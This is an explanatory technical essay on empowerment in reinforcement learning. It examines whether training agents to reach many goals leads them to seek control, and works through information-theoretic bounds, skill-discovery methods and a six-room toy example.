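# Does training an agent to reach many goals make it seek empowerment?

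## Goal-conditioned agents and empowerment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. In the simplest case, a designer specifies the reward for one task and the agent learns that task. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a set of goals, and a single agent learns to reach whichever one it is given.

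Empowerment comes from a different line of work. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005 as a measure, in bits, of how much control an agent has over what happens next. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, because it can bring about more outcomes.

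Control is useful to an agent that must reach many goals, so training an agent to reach many goals may lead it to seek control. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) start from the finding that optimal agents tend to acquire power across a wide range of objectives. They argue that recognising when an AI system is amassing power requires a way to measure it. Empowerment is one of the two existing measures they examine.

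### States, actions and goals

At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). If that probability depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier, the set-up is a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field. A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for acting: for every state, a probability for each action. A reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to each step, and the agent learns to maximise the expected return,

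E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over time steps t.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its undiscounted value.

The six-room map is a toy world with nine states. The agent starts at S and must move to L or R, and it cannot return to S from either. From L it can enter room A or B, and from R it can enter room C, D, E or F. Once it enters a room, it stays there. Every move succeeds, so the agent's two moves determine where it ends up.

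A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) takes the goal g as a second input. If each room is a possible goal, a competent agent at S moves to L when g is A and to R when g is E. During training the goals come from a probability distribution p(g), the goal prior. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the training objective as

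F(π) = E[ −d(s, g) ],

where the average runs over goals from p(g) and over the states that the policy visits while pursuing them, and d is a distance between state and goal. Suppose d is 0 at the goal and 1 everywhere else. Maximising F then amounts to maximising the discounted share of time that the agent spends at its goal. On the map every route takes two steps and the final room is permanent, so this reduces to average success:

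J(π) = Σ p(g) · P(the agent ends in g when it pursues g), summed over goals g.

Choi and colleagues note that the hard part is choosing the goals and the distance, which often requires knowledge of the particular task. The prior p(g) also has to be chosen carefully, because if it puts all its weight on room A, an agent that can only reach room A gets a perfect average score.

### Information and channels

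Empowerment borrows its units from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy is the uncertainty about a random quantity X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, six equally likely rooms have log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, and a foregone conclusion has none. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after someone has observed X. Subtract it from the original uncertainty and the result is the mutual information, the amount that X gives away about Y:

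I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Suppose the agent at S tosses a fair coin to choose between L and R, then picks at random among the rooms reachable from there. Rooms A and B each have probability 1/4 and the other four each have 1/8, so the entropy of the final room is 2.5 bits. Once the first move is known, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit after L and 2 bits after R, or 1.5 bits on average. The first move therefore carries 1 bit of information about the final room. Calculating in the other direction gives the same result, because the first move has 1 bit of entropy and can be inferred with certainty from the final room.

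A communication channel is a fixed rule p(y | x) that turns what a sender transmits into what a receiver gets. The sender cannot change the rule, but can choose how often to send each signal. Channel capacity is the mutual information at the best such choice:

C = max I(X; Y), over all distributions p(x).

### Empowerment as a channel capacity

The idea of 2005 was to treat the world as the channel. The agent is the sender, its actions are the signal, and the message arrives some steps later in the agent's own sensor. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define n-step empowerment as the capacity of that channel. For an agent that observes the full state and starts from s, this is

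Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | S₀ = s), over all distributions p(a₁, …, aₙ) on action sequences.

An agent has no empowerment if its hundred actions all lead to the same perceived result, and one bit if it can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states. Klyubin and colleagues also point out that capacity suits the purpose better than plain mutual information, because mutual information is symmetric and so cannot separate cause from effect, whereas capacity presupposes complete control over the input.

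Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had a largely biological motive. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year, they argue that a chimpanzee's social status, the money in a person's bank account and the sugar around a bacterium have one thing in common, which is that each gives the organism more options. They found a precedent in the board game Othello, where a player with more available moves does better on average.

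In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give a short proof in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field. The action sequence determines the resulting state, so H(S | A) = 0 and the mutual information equals H(S), the entropy of the resulting state. If k states are reachable, this entropy is largest when all k are equally likely, and then equals log₂ k. The agent can always make them equally likely by choosing one sequence that leads to each state and giving each of these sequences probability 1/k.

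Extra routes to the same place do not increase an agent's empowerment. On an open grid with five actions (four directions and staying put), an agent has 25 two-step sequences, but they lead to only 13 different cells, so Klyubin and colleagues give its two-step empowerment as log₂ 13, about 3.7 bits. They also show that empowerment depends on which outcomes count as different. Five-step empowerment on the open grid is 5.93 bits everywhere. Adding a box that the agent can push and observe raises it to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because each combination of agent position and box position is now a separate outcome. If the sensor does not detect the box, empowerment is again 5.93 bits everywhere.

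When there is noise, counting the reachable rooms no longer gives an agent's empowerment. If an agent at L slipped into the wrong room 11 per cent of the time, it could still reach two rooms, but its empowerment would fall from 1 bit to about half a bit. The standard method for noisy channels, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, works in effect by enumeration. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, reject it for large problems because the computation it needs grows exponentially.

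The six-room map has no noise, so counting is enough.

| State | Final rooms in reach | One-step empowerment | Two-step empowerment | Share of six equally likely goals in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 6 | 1 bit | log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits | 1 |
| L | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1/3 |
| R | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2/3 |
| Any final room | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1/6 |

The horizon matters because S appears no better than L when the agent looks only one step ahead. Getting 2.58 bits at S also requires a mixture of sequences that reaches each room with probability 1/6, so the agent has to move to L only one time in three. The fair coin of the earlier example yields only 2.5 bits.

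Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this maximising distribution as a way to score the state. It does not predict what the agent will do. Empowerment in this sense is a property of the agent's state, and is sometimes called potential empowerment to distinguish it from the control that a given set of behaviours actually exerts.

### Fixed sequences and reactive policies

The 2005 definition uses open-loop action sequences, meaning that the agent chooses all n actions in advance and carries them out without observing the results. A policy is closed-loop, because each action depends on the state the agent has reached. The difference disappears in a deterministic world, because a deterministic policy that starts from a known state produces one sequence of actions, which the agent could have chosen in advance.

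Uncertainty restores the value of keeping options open. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the example of a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left passage or the right one. An open-loop planner can consider entering and going left or right, and either plan may run into the obstacle. A closed-loop planner can also consider entering and then taking whichever passage is open, which may make the short route worth taking.

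Salge and colleagues (2013) expected that feedback would make little difference to empowerment in most scenarios, while adding a good deal of computation. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) built a world in which feedback reverses the ranking of states by empowerment. A narrow corridor opens onto a square whose cells alternate like those of a chessboard. On half of the cells only left and right are safe moves, on the other half only up and down, and a wrong move sends the agent to a trap from which it rarely escapes. Because safe moves sometimes leave the agent where it was, an agent that follows a fixed list of moves soon loses track of which kind of cell it occupies and ends up in the trap. Gregor and colleagues computed the exact empowerment of such an open-loop agent for sequences of one to six steps. It is low in the square and drops further as the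 sequences get longer, so an agent that maximised it would stay in the corridor. An agent that observes its cell before each move can cross the square safely, and its empowerment there grows with the number of steps it may take.

They also trained open-loop and closed-loop agents on noisy grids. In the largest, a four-room grid 25 cells wide with 25 steps to act in, the open-loop agent achieved control equivalent to reaching 4.7 different states, and the closed-loop agent 45.9. These numbers are results from two trained networks, so part of the gap may come from how well each one learned. But the closed-loop value can never be smaller than the open-loop value, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe, because fixed action sequences are a special case of reactive policies.

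Reactive behaviour does create a bookkeeping problem. If the agent's actions respond to what it observes, then actions and observations share information partly because the world influenced the agent, and that share is not control. Abel and colleagues set the original definition beside a later one by Philippe Capdepuy, which replaces mutual information with directed information,

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), summed over steps i.

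Each term counts only what the actions so far add to the prediction of the next observation O, given the observations before it.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each reactive policy a code z, calls the resulting behaviour a skill, and measures the mutual information between z and a future state. The agent receives z at the start, so later events can't affect z. If z is replaced with a goal g, π(a | s, z) becomes a goal-conditioned policy.

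### From reaching goals to seeking control

The last two columns of the table rank the states in the same order. If six goals are equally likely, an agent can still reach four of them from R but only two from L, and R also has higher empowerment. An agent that must reach many goals does better from states that keep many outcomes reachable. Does training an agent on many goals make it seek such states?

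The case that training an agent to reach many goals makes it seek empowerment starts with a question from Ji and colleagues about where an agent should go if it expects a task but does not yet have it. The obvious answer is somewhere with easy access to many other states. Empowerment is one way to make that precise, and POWER, which averages the best attainable value over many reward functions, is another. Salge and colleagues similarly argue for what they call the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that a drive for empowerment is useful for a range of goals. But even if they are right, that is no argument that training an agent to reach many goals gives it such a drive.

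There are also reasons for doubt. Salge and colleagues themselves warn that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not seek out a goal state where empowerment is low, and all six rooms are such states. They also treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so by their standard every successful run on the map leaves a goal-reaching agent in a state equivalent to death.

The agreement in the table depends on the prior over goals, p(g). If all of p(g) is on room A, an agent at L always succeeds and an agent at R never does. Their empowerment stays at 1 bit and 2 bits, respectively, because the definition of empowerment doesn't include goals.

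Most importantly, J rewards the agent for reaching the goal and has no term for being at R rather than L on the way. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) build empowerment-seeking agents from skill-learning methods. They state that skill learning is not empowerment, and they train a separate policy to find the states from which many skills work. Learning to use control from any starting state may be different from learning to go where there is more of it.

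## How goal-reaching becomes a bound on mutual information

Average success J is how often an agent reaches its goal, and empowerment measures the agent's control in bits. Choi and colleagues showed in 2021 that the two are closely related, because an agent that learns to reach goals is maximising a lower bound on the mutual information between the goal it receives and the states it visits. The derivation also shows where goal-reaching and empowerment differ.

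### Replacing the posterior with a model

Let Z be the code that the agent receives at the start, which may be a skill or a goal, and let S be a state that it visits while following that code. In general S follows the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state from a given start. On the six-room map it is enough to let S be the final room. The mutual information is

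I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = H(Z) + E[ log p(z | s) ].

The entropy H(Z) is easy to compute, because the designer usually chooses p(z). The posterior p(z | s), the probability that the agent was following skill z given that it is in state s, is harder. Computing it with Bayes' rule requires knowing how often every skill visits every state, which is unknown for a robot with a camera.

The way round is to use a model q(z | s) instead, which can be any distribution over codes that a computer can evaluate. This introduces an error, but always in the same direction. For every state s,

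E[ log p(z | s) − log q(z | s) ] ≥ 0, averaged over z from p(z | s).

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative and is zero only when they coincide. Averaging over states gives

I(Z; S) ≥ H(Z) + E[ log q(z | s) ] = E[ log q(z | s) − log p(z) ].

This is the Barber–Agakov bound, named after David Barber and Felix Agakov. Mohamed and Rezende used it to estimate empowerment, with action sequences in place of Z. The bound falls short of the true value by exactly the average mismatch between p and q. In practice, the agent can estimate the right-hand side by acting and recording what happens, without needing a model of how the world works.

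Two things can raise the right-hand side: a better q and a better policy. Training alternates between them. With the policy held fixed, improving q is ordinary supervised learning, in which a classifier learns to name the code from the states that the agent visited. With q held fixed, improving the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

r(s, z) = log q(z | s) − log p(z).

Researchers often call q the discriminator. The agent earns the most reward in states that reveal which code it is following. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) describes the arrangement as a cooperative game. An imitator receives a goal and has a fixed number of actions to communicate it. A teacher sees only the final state and must pick the goal from a list of candidates. Both do well when the teacher picks correctly.

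### From the discriminator to distance

Nothing in the derivation requires q to learn. Choi and colleagues let the codes be states, so that z is a goal g, and fix q as a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the state that the agent has reached, with a constant spread σ. In natural logarithms,

log q(g | s) = −‖g − s‖² / 2σ² + constant.

Neither the term log p(g) nor the factor 2σ² depends on what the agent does, so neither affects which policy is best. The remaining term is the negative squared distance to the goal, which is the goal-conditioned objective F(π) = E[ −d(s, g) ] with squared distance for d. Ordinary goal-conditioned training therefore carries out only the policy half of the procedure.

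The rooms on the six-room map have no distances between them, so a fixed q has to take a simpler form there. Let it put probability c on the goal that matches the room reached, and (1 − c)/5 on each of the other goals. With six equally likely goals, the bound becomes

log₂ 6 + J log₂ c + (1 − J) log₂((1 − c)/5).

This bound is linear in J and increases with J as long as c is above 1/6, so any policy that maximises average success also maximises the bound.

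Suppose the agent reaches its goal 90 per cent of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other five rooms. Moves on the map never fail, so the errors come from imperfect training. Given the final room, the posterior is then 0.9 for the matching goal and 0.02 for each of the others, and setting c = 0.9 makes q equal to it. A success scores 2.58 − 0.15 = 2.43 bits and a failure scores −3.06 bits, for an average of 1.88 bits. Because q equals the posterior, this average is also the true mutual information. The empowerment of S is still 2.58 bits. The 1.88 bits are the agent's effective empowerment, the control that its present behaviours exert.

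The formula is a case of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. For these goals it depends only on J, not on where the agent ends up when it fails, so any policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time must carry at least 1.88 bits. If the agent always ended in B when it failed to reach A, in C when it failed to reach B, and so on round the map, the true figure would be 2.12 bits. The minimum also rises with the number of goals. A 90 per cent success rate on 1,000 equally likely goals requires at least 8.5 bits. An agent therefore cannot be good at reaching many distinct goals without having a lot of control from its starting state.

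### What a fixed discriminator costs

The converse is false, because an agent can exert full control and still fail at every goal. Suppose an agent enters B when its goal is A, C when its goal is B, and so on, up to A when its goal is F. Its success rate is zero, but the goal can be inferred with certainty from the final room, so the mutual information is the full 2.58 bits. With q fixed at c = 0.5, the bound is −0.74 bits, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. If q were trained, it would learn this mapping and the bound would rise to 2.58 bits. The agent would then receive the maximum reward without ever reaching its goal.

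Fixing q therefore makes the bound loose, but it also ties each goal to a particular state. Even for the agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the bound at c = 0.5 is 1.35 bits, while the true value is 1.88. Choi and colleagues accept that a fixed q generally gives a very loose bound, and they credit the unchanging reward for the stability of goal-conditioned training. In skill learning, the reward changes whenever q does.

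### Four ways to fill in the same objective

Several skill-discovery methods, which train an agent without external reward, maximise this same bound, although some add terms or alter the reward in practice. They differ in what Z is, how they choose its prior, and what form q takes.

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), introduced by Gregor and colleagues in 2016, calls its codes options. Each option is a policy that also determines when to stop, and q infers the option from the start and final states. VIC can also learn the prior, by choosing an option more often when it has earned a high reward. In a noisy grid world with 30 options and a fixed uniform prior, different options learned to navigate to different places. With neural networks, VIC failed until Gregor and colleagues alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the reward with the policy fixed. VIC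 also discourages exploration. When an agent first enters a state, q has not yet learned to associate that state with any option, so the agent gets a low reward.

A second version of VIC drops the separate codes and has q infer the agent's actions from the final observation. Gregor and colleagues tried it on images of two handwritten digits, where the agent could change which digits appeared but not the handwriting. There were 3.6 billion possible images and 100 controllable outcomes, and the trained agent achieved control equivalent to 99.5 of them. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that randomness in the environment biases the reward in this version, so training can stop below the maximum.

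Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, replaced the learned prior with a fixed uniform one over a finite set of skills. They had found that a learned prior gives more probability to skills that are already diverse, so only those get further practice. On a simulated two-legged runner, VIC soon sampled only a handful of skills. Their method, DIAYN, also applies q to every state along the way and adds a bonus for random actions, which is not part of the mutual information between skills and states. With no task reward, the runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips.

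DISCERN, the method of Warde-Farley and colleagues, is closer to goal-reaching. It draws its goals uniformly from a buffer of past observations that changes as the agent gains experience. Its q compares the final state with the true goal and a set of decoys, using a learned measure of similarity. The agent's reward is that similarity, with negative values set to zero, instead of log q, because Warde-Farley and colleagues found it less noisy. The policy therefore doesn't maximise the bound exactly.

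*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) proposed VISR, in which a code is a vector w of length one and q is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere. The reward then reduces to the product φ(s)·w, where φ(s) is a learned description of the state, so the agent can work out a new task by regression. After 250 million steps without rewards and 100,000 steps with them, VISR reached human-level scores on 12 of 57 Atari games. But *APS* (2021) reports that VISR explores inefficiently. In experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, *Unsupervised Discovery of Continuous Skills on a Sphere* (2023) found that VISR's q was too inexpressive to learn diverse skills and that DIAYN learned more slowly as the number of skills grew.

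| Method | What Z is | Prior | Model q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned training | A state | Chosen by the designer | Fixed Gaussian around the state reached |
| VIC | An option | Learned, or fixed and uniform | Learned, from the start and final states |
| DIAYN | One of a finite set of skills | Fixed and uniform | Learned classifier, applied at every state |
| DISCERN | A past observation | Uniform over a changing buffer | Learned similarity, tested against decoys |
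| VISR | A vector of length one | Fixed and uniform | Von Mises–Fisher around learned features |

### Mutual information without capacity

Most of these methods, like ordinary goal-conditioned training, fix the prior, so they maximise mutual information for that prior only. Empowerment requires the prior that maximises mutual information, so Mohamed and Rezende train the distribution over action sequences as well as q. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of such methods, calls the fixed-prior version a "modified empowerment principle".

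On the map, suppose the agent's goal is room A with probability 1/2 and each of the other rooms with probability 1/10. An agent that never fails then has a mutual information of 2.16 bits, while the empowerment is 2.58 bits. More training can't close the gap, because mutual information never exceeds H(Z), the entropy of the goals.

A fixed prior restricts an agent less when the codes have no set meaning. Suppose an agent at L receives one of six equally likely codes. It can use three of them for room A and three for room B, and so achieve the full 1 bit that L allows. If the codes are goals and q is fixed, the agent can't reach four of the six, and it earns the same reward for those four whichever room it enters. Goal-conditioned training therefore doesn't discourage it from entering A for all four, which would reduce the mutual information to 0.65 bits.

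Another difference is that empowerment is defined for a particular state, whereas I(Z; S) in DIAYN pools the states that the agent visits over a whole episode. Choi and colleagues use the pooled version, though they note that the mutual information between the code and the next state, given the current state, is closer to the classical definition of empowerment.

### What happened when Choi and colleagues let q learn

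If goal-conditioned training is the case where q learns nothing, we can let q learn a little and see what changes, as Choi and colleagues did in simulations in 2021. Their simplest variant keeps the Gaussian centred on the state reached but learns its spread, σ, separately for each dimension. They tested it on a point mass moving in several dimensions, some with strong random wind. With two dimensions, σ settled at 0.368 for the calm one and 1.648 for the windy one. In the reward they report, an error in the calm dimension therefore counts about four and a half times as much as an equal error in the windy one. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent learned to reach goals in the calm dimension faster than an agent with a constant σ.

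A fixed q penalises the agent equally for missing a goal in either dimension, even if the wind makes one of them impossible to control. Learning the spread of q shifts the reward towards what the agent can control, which is a small step from goal-reaching towards empowerment.

Another variant learns a linear map from observations to goals. Choi and colleagues scrambled the coordinates of a point mass before the agent saw them, and the learned map recovered the two original dimensions, up to rotation and reflection. The map also recovered them when the scrambling spread them over ten dimensions.

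Giving q more freedom than this did not always help. A neural network can easily learn to tell skills apart while they are still nearly random, which leaves the policy with a reward that changes abruptly and is hard to learn from. Choi and colleagues countered this with spectral normalisation, which forces the network's output to vary smoothly. On a point mass with 20 skills, it raised the discriminator's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.96, but with 50 skills the accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.78.

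Their largest gain came from adapting hindsight experience replay, a technique from goal-conditioned training that treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. Skills have no such obvious substitute, so posterior relabelling uses q to choose one. After an episode that ends in state s, it draws a new code from q(z | s) and trains the policy as if the agent had been following that code all along. With 1,000 skills, this raised the discriminator's accuracy from 0.101 to 0.762 on the Humanoid, a simulated human body, but only from 0.005 to 0.028 on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

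The Humanoid result also shows how loose the bound can be when q does learn. Without relabelling, the estimated bound was −8.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But the discriminator identified the right skill about 10 per cent of the time, a hundred times more often than chance, so the codes must have carried some information. With relabelling, the bound rose to 3.4 nats, where the maximum possible is 6.9.

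Choi and colleagues tested whether relabelling also made the skills better at reaching states that someone might care about. They took target states from agents that they had trained to move at set speeds, used q to convert each target into a code, and measured how far the resulting velocity was from the target. On the Humanoid, relabelling reduced this error and raised the accuracy with 10 or 20 skills. With 50 or more skills, it still raised the accuracy but made the velocity error worse, increasing it from 0.325 to 1.569 with 1,000 skills. This is a milder version of the agent that always enters the wrong room, because skills can become much easier to tell apart while getting worse at producing the movements that a designer wants.

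### Telling skills apart and moving far

Mutual information also doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are. A robot can achieve log₂ 6 bits by holding its leg at six slightly different angles or by walking to six different rooms. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that this is why skill-discovery methods tend to learn static poses and explore little. They replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which defines mutual information, with a Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. They measure how far apart two states are by the number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other.

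In METRA the agent's reward for a step from s to s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z,

where φ is a learned map that may place neighbouring states at most one unit apart. The agent earns reward by moving as far as it can in the direction z. Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, and it was the only one to learn varied ways of moving about on a four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images alone. The skills also served for reaching goals without further training, because the direction from φ(s) to φ(g) indicates which skill to use.

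METRA seemed to show that skill learning should give up on mutual information. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, disagree, at least in part. They prove that METRA's objective for learning φ is approximately a Barber–Agakov bound after all, on the mutual information between the code and a pair of successive states. The corresponding q gives the reward

log q − log p = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z − log E[ exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))·z′) ],

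where the average runs over random codes z′. The first term is METRA's reward. The term after the minus sign grows with the length of the step φ(s′) − φ(s), so it penalises the agent for moving far, and METRA leaves it out. Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method on this basis, contrastive successor features, which learns φ from the full bound and trains the policy on the first term alone. Across six simulated control tasks it performed roughly on a par with METRA.

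They then put the missing term back, so that the policy maximised only the bound on mutual information. On the Ant, this method failed to discover skills. This is one ablation on one simulated robot, but it fits what Park and colleagues found with the older methods. Mutual information worked well for learning the representation but badly as the policy's only reward.

In goal-conditioned training, the agent spreads out for a different reason. The codes are places, so if the goal prior p(g) includes distant ones, the agent has to travel to succeed. How far it learns to go therefore depends largely on p(g), which is fixed in the bound on mutual information.

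## Exercising control and moving to where control is greatest

Researchers use the word "empowerment" for two objectives. An agent may learn to exercise control from wherever it starts, or it may learn to go where more control is available, and only the second objective amounts to keeping options open.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues use a hiker on a mountain to explain the difference between exercising control and moving to where it is greatest. At the peak she can take any of many trails down, and her choice decides where she ends up. As she descends, she exercises that control and gives up the other trails. A hiker lower down can instead climb to the peak and stay there, where she has plenty of control but doesn't use it.

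### Effective and potential empowerment

Let Z be the code that selects a skill, and let S₊ be a future state drawn from the skill's occupancy measure. The effective empowerment of a set of skills π at a starting state s is the information that the code carries into that future state:

E_eff(π, s) = I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s).

Potential empowerment is the value that the best set of skills would achieve from the same state:

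E_pot(s) = max E_eff(π, s), over all sets of skills π.

Both formulas take s as given, so neither gives the agent a reason to be in one state rather than another. For that, Ji and colleagues define a further policy, which receives no code and no goal. They call it a potential-empowerment policy, and it maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ E_pot(sₜ) ], summed over time steps t.

Its reward at each step is the potential empowerment of the state it occupies.

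They credit the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010). Capdepuy points out that channel capacity is a potential quantity. It doesn't depend on the agent's actual controller, so it differs from the amount of information the agent actually sends. He also worked out how an agent that maximised this potential quantity would behave. With a model of its world, the agent could estimate the empowerment of every state and plan a route to the states where it is highest. Capdepuy expected such an agent to move to a highly empowered state and stay there, returning if noise pushed it away.

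Skill-learning methods usually fix the distribution over codes. Ji and colleagues show that whether these methods can still reach the potential value, which is the channel capacity, depends on the kind of code. Suppose one action always leads to a red room, while another leads to a blue room half the time and to the red room otherwise. The capacity is 0.322 bits, and reaching it means using the unreliable action 40 per cent of the time. With two equally likely codes, the agent has to use each action half the time, which gives 0.311 bits. A finite set of equally likely skills, as in DIAYN, can therefore fall short of capacity even with perfect training. If the code is instead a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the agent can assign 40 per cent of the range to the unreliable action and reach capacity.

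In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) use "empowerment" and "mutual information skill learning" interchangeably. They define empowerment as a maximum, but the training they describe improves one set of skills under a fixed distribution of codes, which raises effective empowerment. A reader who sees that an agent "maximises empowerment" could easily conclude that it seeks out powerful positions, when it may have learned only to make good use of the position it was given.

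### A known goal on the six-room map

Suppose the six rooms are equally likely goals, and the agent at S learns its goal before it moves. A perfectly trained agent always reaches its goal, so an observer can identify the goal from the final room. The agent therefore transmits the full 2.58 bits, and its effective empowerment equals the potential empowerment of S, which is the most control any agent could exercise from there.

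But one time in three, the goal is A or B and the agent enters L, where potential empowerment is only 1 bit, compared with 2 bits in R. A potential-empowerment policy would never enter L, because with the two-step values and γ = 0.9, the route through R earns 2.58 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.38 and the route through L earns 3.48. The final rooms add nothing to either total. If the potential-empowerment policy made the agent's first move and the goal-conditioned policy made the second, the agent would never reach A or B, and its average success would fall from 1 to 2/3.

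The agent enters R twice as often as L because R leads to four of the six goals, and it goes there exactly when its goal requires it. If room A were the goal with probability 1/2 and each of the other rooms with probability 1/10, the same policy would enter L 60 per cent of the time without retraining. How often the agent enters R therefore depends on the goal prior and is no evidence of a drive for control.

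Better evidence would come from a goal that the agent can reach equally well by either route. Suppose the goal were a seventh room that opened off both L and R. The goal-conditioned objective would score both routes the same, so the current goal would not explain why an agent always went through R. The agent might be preserving its options, but the preference could also be an accident of training.

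Skill learning does not create the missing preference either. In DIAYN the agent earns the discriminator's reward, log q(z | s) − log p(z), at every state it visits. Suppose six equally likely skills lead to the six rooms. Only two of them pass through L, so an agent at L earns log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Four of them pass through R, so an agent at R earns log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits. On this map, the intermediate reward is higher at L, where fewer options remain, because the discriminator can identify the skill more accurately when fewer skills pass through a state.

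In an example from Bastankhah and colleagues, an agent arrives next to a door that is randomly open half the time and locked the other half. The agent takes the same actions to get there either way, so seeing whether the door is open doesn't help the discriminator identify which skill the agent was following. The agent therefore gets the same reward for arriving, even though an open door gives it much more control over what happens next. It may get more reward later by going through the door, but it gets none just for being able to go through.

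### Potential empowerment as a radius

If potential empowerment is a property of a state, we should be able to describe it without mentioning particular skills, and a geometric result does this. The result starts from *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), which represents each policy by its occupancy measure. In a world with n states, an occupancy measure is a list of n numbers that add up to 1, so it is a point in n-dimensional space.

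An agent can't achieve every such point, because the world limits where it can go. But if two points are achievable, so is any mixture of them. The achievable points therefore form a polytope, a solid shape with flat faces and corners. On the six-room map, we can consider only the final rooms. From S the agent can produce any distribution over the six final rooms, so its polytope has a corner for each room. From R the polytope is a tetrahedron with corners at C, D, E and F. From L it is the line segment between A and B, and from a final room it is a single point.

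The corners matter because, for every reward function that assigns a number to each state, some corner is optimal. The expected return is the sum of those numbers weighted by the occupancy measure, and such a sum always reaches its maximum at a corner (possibly at several). Every corner is also optimal for some reward function.

Mutual information also has a geometric form. Write p_z for the occupancy measure of skill z, and p̄ for the average over all the skills. Then

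I(Z; S₊) = E[ D(p_z ‖ p̄) ], averaged over codes z,

where D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log₂(p(s)/q(s)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It behaves roughly like a distance, although D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) generally differ. Mutual information is thus the average distance of the skills from their own centre.

We can treat the agent that tosses a fair coin at S and then picks a room at random from those in reach as having six skills, one per room. Their average puts a probability of 1/4 on each of A and B, and 1/8 on each of the other four rooms. The skills for A and B are 2 bits from the average and the other four are 3 bits away, so the mean distance is 2.5 bits, the same as before. The mean distance can rise if the agent uses the more distant skills more often, which pulls the average towards them. It stops rising when all six skills are equally likely and lie 2.58 bits from the average.

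Eysenbach and colleagues show that this holds in general. When the mutual information is at its maximum, every skill in use is equally far from the average, and no achievable occupancy measure is farther away. These skills all lie at corners of the polytope.

Their analysis concerns one polytope for the whole problem. Ji and colleagues give each starting state s its own polytope P(s), containing the occupancy measures that the agent can achieve from s, and prove that

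E_pot(s) = min over q of max over p of D(p ‖ q),

where p ranges over P(s) and q over all distributions on states. The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler radius of the polytope. To find it, place a centre q so that the farthest point of the polytope is as near as possible, and measure the distance to that point.

The main step of the proof is short. For any choice of q,

E[ D(p_z ‖ q) ] = I(Z; S₊) + D(p̄ ‖ q).

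The last term is never negative, so the mutual information can't exceed the average distance from q, which can't exceed the largest distance. Therefore no set of skills can carry more information than the radius. The best set reaches this limit, because its average p̄ is the centre and nothing in the polytope is farther from p̄ than the skills in use.

On the map, the radius at each state equals its two-step empowerment. The theorem also holds with noise. If an agent at L sometimes slips into the wrong room, the polytope for L still has two corners, but they are closer together, so the radius is smaller.

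A potential-empowerment policy can be seen as a search for the starting state with the largest radius. Ji and colleagues computed one for a small grid in which the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, with a key at the top. The agent needs the key to enter parts of the grid. The policy picks up the key and then goes to the middle of the room, from which it can carry out the most distinguishable skills. It collects the key on every run, without being rewarded for it, because the key enlarges the polytope. Ji and colleagues also relate potential empowerment to travel times and to performance on later tasks, with important exceptions.

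### The policies that skills leave out

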